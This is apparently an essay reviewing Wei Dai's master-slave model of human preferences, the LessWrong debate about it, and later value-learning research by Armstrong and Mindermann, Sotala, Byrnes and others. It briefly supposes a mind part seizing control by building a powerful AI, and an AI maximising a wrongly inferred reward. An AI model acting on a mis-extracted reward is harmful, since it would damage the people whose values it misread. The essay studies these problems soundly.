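Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that some people are better at conflict than others and can expect to gain more from fighting. A reader named Rob replied that this advantage needn't prevent a deal, as long as fighting uses up resources and neither side is overconfident. Suppose two sides are fighting over something worth 100, and the fight would destroy 20 and leave 80 for the winner. A side that wins nine times out of ten can expect 72 from fighting, and its opponent can expect 8. A split of 82 to 18 leaves each side 10 better off, so the advantage changes the terms of the deal but doesn't prevent one. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the researcher Brian Tomasik draws a similar conclusion about agents with different values who compete for power.

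Rob's argument has exceptions, such as an indivisible prize. Hanson agreed that in some situations the parties can't create or enforce a deal that would benefit everyone.

Dai didn't understand the rationale for a compromise and asked for an explanation. Hanson replied in the comments that the two parts could settle on values that need less adjusting, though they would lose some useful hypocrisy. If the slave wanted something closer to what the master wants, the master would have to replace the slave's values less often. But the slave would then be less honest when it denied seeking status, and the agent would lose some of the trust its sincerity had earned.

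Alexander (2011) argued in *No Negotiation With Unconscious* that the unconscious cannot be a party to any deal. It responds to rewards and punishments, not to promises, so it won't keep its side of a bargain. He accepted that suppressing every unconscious desire is a mistake, and compared it to putting out every small wildfire, which lets fuel build up until a huge one starts. Forest managers now allow controlled burns to limit the damage, and on this analogy a person can indulge some unconscious desires for the same reason, without owing the unconscious anything.

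One commenter described reading about techniques against procrastination and then avoiding them for fear that they would work. Another pointed out that someone who wants heroin will invent new ways to get it. Both behaviours look more goal-directed than a wildfire. It is therefore still an open factual question whether the human unconscious can bargain, and Alexander's button test is one way to approach it. In Dai's agent, the master has goals, but the slave doesn't know that the master exists, so the two can't negotiate until someone tells the slave.

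Alexander had already asked Hanson whether he meant that people have a moral duty to respect their unconscious, as they would another person, or just that inner peace would benefit the conscious mind. Hanson's arguments for peace mostly support the second claim. So do pjeby's pages of advice in the same discussion, since he held that people who ignore their unconscious goals will keep losing to them. Alexander was happy to accept that as practical advice. But an argument from mutual benefit applies only while each side needs the other or can hurt it.

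### When the slave can win outright

Dai asked Hanson about a case in which that condition fails. Suppose the slave could take over completely, either by modifying itself or by creating a powerful AI with values of its choosing, and the master couldn't stop it in time. Would the slave have an ethical obligation to respect the master's preferences?

In the numerical example, this is like giving one side a certain victory that destroys nothing. That side can expect the full 100 by fighting, so any deal would leave it with less. If the slave owes the master a share anyway, the reason must be moral, such as fairness or Vassar's rule about weaker beings.

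Hanson answered that he could hardly imagine such a takeover without a complete redesign of the human mind, since neither part can function without the other. Someone objected that the question had specified all-powerful AIs. Hanson then said that there were so many possible redesigns that he hardly knew where to begin, and that it was hard to have reliable opinions about them. A reader asked for his simplest guess, with as many disclaimers as he liked.

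Hanson's caution is reasonable as a view about real brains. But Dai asked what one part would owe another if it could win, and a person can answer that without knowing how to redesign a brain. People regularly decide what the strong owe the weak without being able to explain how the strong gained their power.

Hanson's *Beware Commitment* comes closer to an answer. It distinguishes "far" thinking, which is idealistic and about distant matters, from "near" thinking, which is practical and about immediate ones. It describes a study of programs that people felt they should support but didn't necessarily want, such as a policy on gas prices. People supported these programs more when told they would start in the distant future, for instance in two years, than when told they would start as soon as possible. Hanson adds that people praise decisions made in an idealistic frame of mind but rarely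 sign contracts that would force them to act on their ideals, for example by losing weight. He sees the mind as a delicate balance between the two tendencies and warns against letting one side "win big". He considers Yudkowsky's plan to give an all-powerful AI a fixed summary of our best ideals an extreme example of this.

Vassar objected that Yudkowsky had no such fixed summary in mind. Hanson conceded that an AI that did what people would choose if they knew more and thought faster couldn't, by definition, favour idealistic thinking by mistake. But he worried that people would be thinking idealistically when they chose the many details needed to make such an AI run.

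This makes Vassar's point about who designs the AI look less reassuring, because a procedure written by the conscious mind may favour that mind even if it is meant to be fair to both parts. The near and far minds don't match the master and slave exactly, since people are often fully conscious of practical, selfish choices. But the warning applies to any design process in which only one part can speak.

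### Telling the slave about the master

Yudkowsky replied to Dai by imagining a meeting with aliens who had such minds, and one of his three questions was whether the slave is literally conscious and the master unconscious. Dai allowed that assumption if it helped, but said that in real life nobody can be certain what is conscious, and that the master might be conscious but unable to speak. If the master is conscious, the argument from consciousness gives no reason to ignore it, and Hanson's remark about undetected experiences becomes a serious objection.

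Yudkowsky also asked whether the slave might want to help him if it were in control, while the master would use him or take him apart. If so, an outsider would have a reason to side with the slave. Dai answered that the slave might want to help, depending on its values at the time, but that the master might help too if doing so brought it status or power. Another commenter added that an altruistic slave might make great sacrifices to take Yudkowsky apart, for the sake of something the master wouldn't bother to protect. An outsider therefore can't assume that the slave is safer than the master.

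Dai said he didn't know what happens when someone tells the slave about the master and asks it what should be done, and that this was one of the questions he was asking himself.

Any procedure that extrapolates the slave's preferences has to answer this question, because the master's existence is one of the most important facts the slave doesn't know. The number theorist might decide that its love of mathematics was a trick and give it up. It might keep that love and try to protect it from further changes by the master, or it might decide that it had wanted status all along. The answer could depend on which values it held when it learned about the master, so Dai's problem about timing would return. The master could also interfere, for example by giving the slave a terminal value against thinking about the master, like the one it gave the slave against wire-heading.

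Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about how people should react to similar news. *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* says people who discover their own hypocrisy can either start living up to their ideals or admit that they care about them less than they thought. Hanson expected most people to try to live up to their ideals and mainly add new layers of self-deception, and he advised accepting the lower motives. Yudkowsky replied that even if he was wrong about the causes of his actions, his ideals were still the ones he had chosen, and his task was to enforce them.

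In principle, someone could find out what a slave would say by asking it, but whether its answer should decide whose values count is a moral question. Someone who regards the slave as a subroutine would give its opinion no special authority, however well informed it was. If Dai's model is roughly true of people, its readers were slaves who had just learned about their masters, and they disagreed about what to do.

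## What value learning would extract, and how later work took up the question

Value learning means designing an AI to infer what people value from their behaviour, words or brains, and to act on what it infers. Dai asked what values such an AI would infer for his agent, but he gave no figures, so the following example uses invented ones.

Each year for 20 years, the agent works on either mathematics or politics. In years 1 to 10, a year of mathematics brings 3 units of status and a year of politics brings 1. From year 11, mathematics brings 1 and politics brings 3. The master wants as much status as possible, so it gives the slave a terminal value for mathematics and replaces it with one for politics at the start of year 11. The slave does what it values and earns 60 units, the maximum possible.

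### Four learners and one agent

Suppose one learner watches the agent in years 1 to 10, another watches it in years 11 to 20, and both assume that people choose what they value. The first concludes that the agent prefers mathematics, and the second concludes that it prefers politics. Both have read their evidence correctly, but they would help the agent in opposite ways. If an AI acted on the first conclusion and kept the agent in mathematics for the second decade, the agent would earn 10 units of status in those years instead of 30, and the slave would spend the decade on work it no longer cared about.

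A third learner uses the choices from all 20 years. If it can only give each activity a fixed value, either ranking explains just 10 of the 20 choices. The best fit is then an agent that is indifferent and picks at random, which gives the observed sequence a probability of about one in a million. If status is also a possible goal, it alone explains every choice, so the learner infers that the agent wants status.

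A fourth learner asks the agent what it values. In year 5 the agent says it loves mathematics for its own sake. In year 15 it says that mathematics was a waste of time and that it wants to do good through politics. It both times sincerely denies seeking status.

The third learner seems to have done best, since it had the most data and explained all of it, but other explanations fit the same choices. For example, the agent's tastes might simply change after ten years. More data could rule this out. If the status figures swapped back in year 21 and the agent returned to mathematics, age would no longer explain its choices.

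No such test could rule out certain other explanations. Imagine an agent that wants to do mathematics all its life but weakly gives in to politics whenever politics brings more status. Whatever the figures are, it makes the same choice every year as a status-seeker, and so does Dai's pair of a status-seeking master and a slave with changing values. No record of choices can distinguish these descriptions, but the right way to help depends on which one is true. The status-seeker would want fame, while the weak-willed mathematician would want help resisting the temptation of status.

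A learner that could examine the agent's brain might do better, because the master is part of the brain. It might find the master's goals and observe how the master changes the slave's. The learner would then know, as Dai's readers do, that the agent has two sets of goals, but it would still need a reason to serve one rather than the other.

### A theory of flaws

Readers of *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* raised this difficulty in 2009. Mitchell Porter, who also denied that physics contains preferences, pointed out that choosing how to extract values already requires values.

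Dai agreed that this was part of the problem but thought Porter was exaggerating it. He argued that we know in principle how to turn a utility function into a physical object, by writing an AI with that function and specifying the machine it runs on. So we could go backwards, by taking an object and searching every possible implementation of every utility function for a match.

Another commenter objected that a human would not match any AI built around an explicit preference, and that if a human did, there would be nothing left to work out. Dai replied that he had meant to include flawed implementations. He conceded that two different utility functions might then match the same object, so the method would also need a theory of "implementation flaws" to determine which implementation was more flawed. The commenter found this much too vague.

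The agent in the invented example is either a flawless status-seeker or a flawed mathematician, and we would need the missing theory to tell which. Someone in the same thread observed that one agent's bias is another agent's heuristic, and that the two agents might be physically identical. Another commenter thought some cases were clear, such as a thermostat, whose workings closely match a function that compares the actual temperature with a desired one. Someone replied that two agents with different preferences might do the same thing in every situation.

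Researchers who build preference-learning systems usually choose which human flaws to model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) allowed for two, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In one common version of hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the value of a reward *d* days away by 1/(1 + *d*). They prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

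Evans and colleagues gave their program three episodes in which an agent ate at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, because temptation could explain the donuts. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. In a related experiment, 120 people also favoured temptation as the explanation when an agent they knew liked the café stopped for donuts on the way there.

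This is a sensible reading of the donuts, but it depends on treating the pull of nearby rewards as a bias rather than as something the agent values. The program also gives each agent a fixed utility function, so it cannot represent a change in values. It would have to attribute the career change of Dai's number theorist to a false belief, a temptation or noise.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

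Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered what can be inferred if nobody specifies the flaws in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with three objects. The policy π states what the person does in every situation. The reward *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner *p* is everything that turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if

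*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner makes the two compatible. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the given policy. So even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation does not rule out any reward. An AI that picked a compatible reward and maximised it might do great damage. They show that its worst-case loss, compared with the best it could have done for the person, is at least half the largest loss any policy could cause.

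Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find three absurd descriptions that are about as short as any can be:

- the person wants nothing, and the planner always produces π;
- the person wants to do exactly what they in fact do at each moment, and is perfectly rational;
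- the person wants to avoid exactly what they in fact do, and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these descriptions is easy to construct from the policy. Every compatible description has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, but a sensible one has to contain more. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifts when they first see an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what people really want would have to include the size of each such error. There would also be another compatible description of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and every bias is reversed.

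Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd descriptions are near the minimum length, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue that sensible descriptions are longer, but they state this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

The invented agent follows a very short policy of doing whichever activity brings more status. Three short accounts fit this policy: the agent wants status and is good at getting it, it wants nothing and follows a rule, or it hates status and always fails to avoid it. Any account that includes the slave's love of mathematics is longer, because it has to describe both the slave's values and the rule for changing them. Preferring simplicity would therefore favour the master over the slave in this small example, but only because leaving the slave out makes the account shorter.

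Asking the agent doesn't avoid the problem, since speech is behaviour too. A learner that takes the agent at its word assumes that the agent reports its values accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because a learner cannot get them from observation. They note that people often agree when they judge what others want and what mistakes they make, so people must already share some normative assumptions.

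In *Literature Review*, a survey of 22 authors' ideas about human values up to early 2019, Turchin and Denkenberger describe Armstrong's suggestion that regret reveals what a person really wanted. They object that someone with a disorder might regret every choice. Dai's agent raises a different problem, because the slave feels the regret and judges its past by whatever values the master installed last. In year 15 it would regret the decade of mathematics. Using regret would therefore favour the slave's values in that year over its earlier values and the master's.

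Other proposals in the survey divide human values differently. Luke Muehlhauser suggested that people have three systems for valuing things and that only the one that plans with a model of the world should count. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots proposed measuring liking by facial expressions, wanting by choices and approving by statements. Jan Kulveit, who models the mind as many sub-agents, warned that an AI could get answers from different sub-agents by wording its questions carefully. If he is right, even an AI that learns values only by asking people questions has to decide which part of a person to ask.

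### Agents that are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) concerns people who do not yet know what they like. One example is a film service whose user tries out genres before finding that they like thrillers most. The user finds out how rewarding each film is, but the service has to infer this from the user's choices alone.

Whether it can do so depends on how the user learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the user's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The service can then find the user's favourite by predicting that it is the user's last choice. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the user's total loss after *T* choices is at most *f*(*T*), the service's total loss is at most 1 + *f*(*T*).

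But it cannot learn how much the user likes anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers might love thrillers and dislike everything else, or might enjoy all genres equally. The viewing record would be the same in either case, so any method of prediction will be badly wrong about one of these users, and its total error will grow in proportion to *T*.

The service can learn more from a user who sometimes picks second-best options. Under the other assumption, the user chooses each option *a* with probability proportional to exp(*β* · *R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is the user's current estimate of its reward and *β* measures how reliably they choose the better option. If *β* is 1 and thrillers are worth one unit more than comedies, the user picks thrillers about 2.7 times as often, so the service can infer the size of the preference from the frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that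 the service's average error then shrinks towards zero if the user's estimates converge on the true reward and the user tries every option often enough. They leave open whether other measures of error have similar guarantees under this assumption.

All these results assume one true reward that stays fixed while the learner discovers it. The master's goals fit this assumption. If the description of each situation includes how much status each activity brings, the service can learn that the agent does mathematics or politics, whichever brings more status, but it still can't tell whether status is the goal.

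The slave doesn't fit the framework because the master changes the slave's reward in year 11, but applying the framework might not reveal this. Suppose the invented agent stays in politics for good after year 20, and assume a fixed reward of 1 for each year of politics and 0 for each year of mathematics. The agent then loses 10 units in its first decade and nothing afterwards, so its average loss shrinks towards zero and it qualifies as a learner. The predictor would infer that the agent had wanted politics all along and took ten years to find out. The slave believes this too after its revelation, but it is false of Dai's agent. If the status figures instead kept swapping every ten years, the average loss would shrink towards zero only if the two activities had equal fixed values, and the agent would seem indifferent between them.

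Later work has studied the difference between discovering a value and acquiring a new one. Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable, and the next essay in the series argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. A reader replied that polling people at various ages would largely settle whether their values change. Polling Dai's agent in years 5 and 15 would show a change, but not whether the agent had learned something or the master had altered its values.

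### The player and the character

Armstrong later planned a way to use normative assumptions. As Turchin and Denkenberger summarise it, an AI would identify a person's preferences, synthesise a utility function from them, and check that the result was not terribly wrong. The preferences would include wishes about the person's own wishes, such as wanting to be more generous.

Kaj Sotala, another AI safety researcher, objected that this plan dealt only with the conscious level of the mind. He based this on an essay by Sarah Constantin, who compares the mind to a game with a player and a character. The player builds the character and decides what it will notice, enjoy and forget. The character is everything a person consciously experiences, and it can only infer the player's strategy. Sotala identified the player with the brain's learning machinery, which searches for a set of emotions, tastes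 and identities that works. He identified the character with whatever set the machinery has found so far.

Armstrong cited a 1950 poll in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When pollsters first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union, the figure rose to 73%. Armstrong inferred that people's values are partly undefined. Sotala replied that opinions like these are strategies for serving deeper values, and that the order of the questions changed only the strategy. He said the same of wanting to be generous, which the learning machinery might have adopted because it predicted social rewards.

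So far this resembles the argument for serving Dai's master, but Sotala did not conclude that an AI should serve the player. He considered several lists of the player's possible goals, including avoiding nine painful feelings and meeting the three needs for autonomy, competence and connection. If the goals are just feelings, an AI could satisfy them by wire-heading. He also doubted that a learning system has values at all, just as a neuron does not value firing. He suspected that what we call human values combines parts of both levels.

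Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might implement such a division, sided with the character. He asked whether a plan based on the character was mistaken, since the choice of which values to serve is a normative assumption that people are free to make. Speaking as a character, he didn't much care what the player wanted. He also gave a factual reason, placing the character in the cortex and the player in older parts of the brain, which he thinks can recognise a scuttling spider or register pain but cannot represent anything as complex as fairness. If he is right, the player is too simple to hold a goal like Dai's "power", and an AI could extract much less from it.

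Sotala answered with an example he called silly. Suppose you feel unsafe, and part of your brain associates cheesecake with safety. You consciously want as much cheesecake as possible and have elaborate theories about why. An AI correctly extracts this wish and fills the world with cheesecake. You feel no safer, and your theories begin to seem hollow.

The example is a good argument against serving the character's current wishes, but a weaker one against serving the character. The wish depends on a false, unconscious prediction that cheesecake will bring safety. Another participant pointed out that such predictions belong to the brain's learned model of the world and that people can query them. Extrapolation is designed to correct mistakes like this. Dai's number theorist is a harder case, because its love of mathematics doesn't rest on a false prediction.

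### Who cited Dai

The discussion between Sotala, Armstrong and Byrnes closely resembles the one under Dai's post, but there is little evidence that it was influenced by it. Sotala credited Constantin and did not mention Dai. Armstrong and Mindermann neither cite Dai's post nor thank him, though they thank Yudkowsky. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite neither Dai nor Armstrong.

Sotala's work has some indirect connections to Dai's model. Its account of the fears behind low self-esteem drew on pjeby, a reader who had criticised the model in 2009. Sotala also pointed readers to *The Elephant in the Brain*, a book Hanson co-wrote about hidden motives. Hanson's ideas had inspired Dai's model too, so a common source could explain much of the resemblance.

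Turchin and Denkenberger's survey is further evidence that the master-slave model had little influence on value learning. Its entry on Dai covers his account of how teams of humans and AIs might develop safer AIs, and his warning that human values may themselves be unsafe. The entry omits the model, although the survey has entries on Hanson's view of hidden motives and Alexander's defence of conscious preferences.

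The best documented case of influence is Alexander's 2010 amendment, which names Dai's model in its subtitle. The list of incoming links under *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* has 31 entries up to February 2026. Twelve date from 2010 and 2011, and 24 are comments rather than posts. The list includes neither Sotala's critique nor Armstrong's plan. Many titles concern status, signaling or career choice, which suggests that readers used the model more often to think about human motives than to test extraction procedures.

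Dai used it that way himself in a later LessWrong exchange about status, where he wrote that many good motives, such as altruism and intellectual curiosity, are linked to status at a deep level. Since people probably can't stop caring about status, he proposed designing norms and institutions to get the most good out of it. The reader he was talking to agreed with the proposal but disputed the model. He distinguished the values he would like to have from the ones that actually move him, for example when he plays a game although he thinks he should be reading a research paper. He thought the master could alter only the values that move him. Big decisions depended on the values he would like to have, he said, so a revelation like the number theorist's couldn't happen to him. But the slave in Dai's model would say the same, because it never notices the master altering its values, so the reader's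 confidence is weak evidence either way.

The post has attracted new attention recently, with seven of the links to it dating from October 2025 or later. Three of these appeared in February 2026, in a post titled *Whence unchangeable values?*, a comment on a proposal to make AI accountable to human emotion, and a comment in a discussion of Byrnes's views on AI and human motivation. The last comment connects Dai's model to the work of Byrnes, who had defended the character against the player, a connection the earlier debate had lacked.
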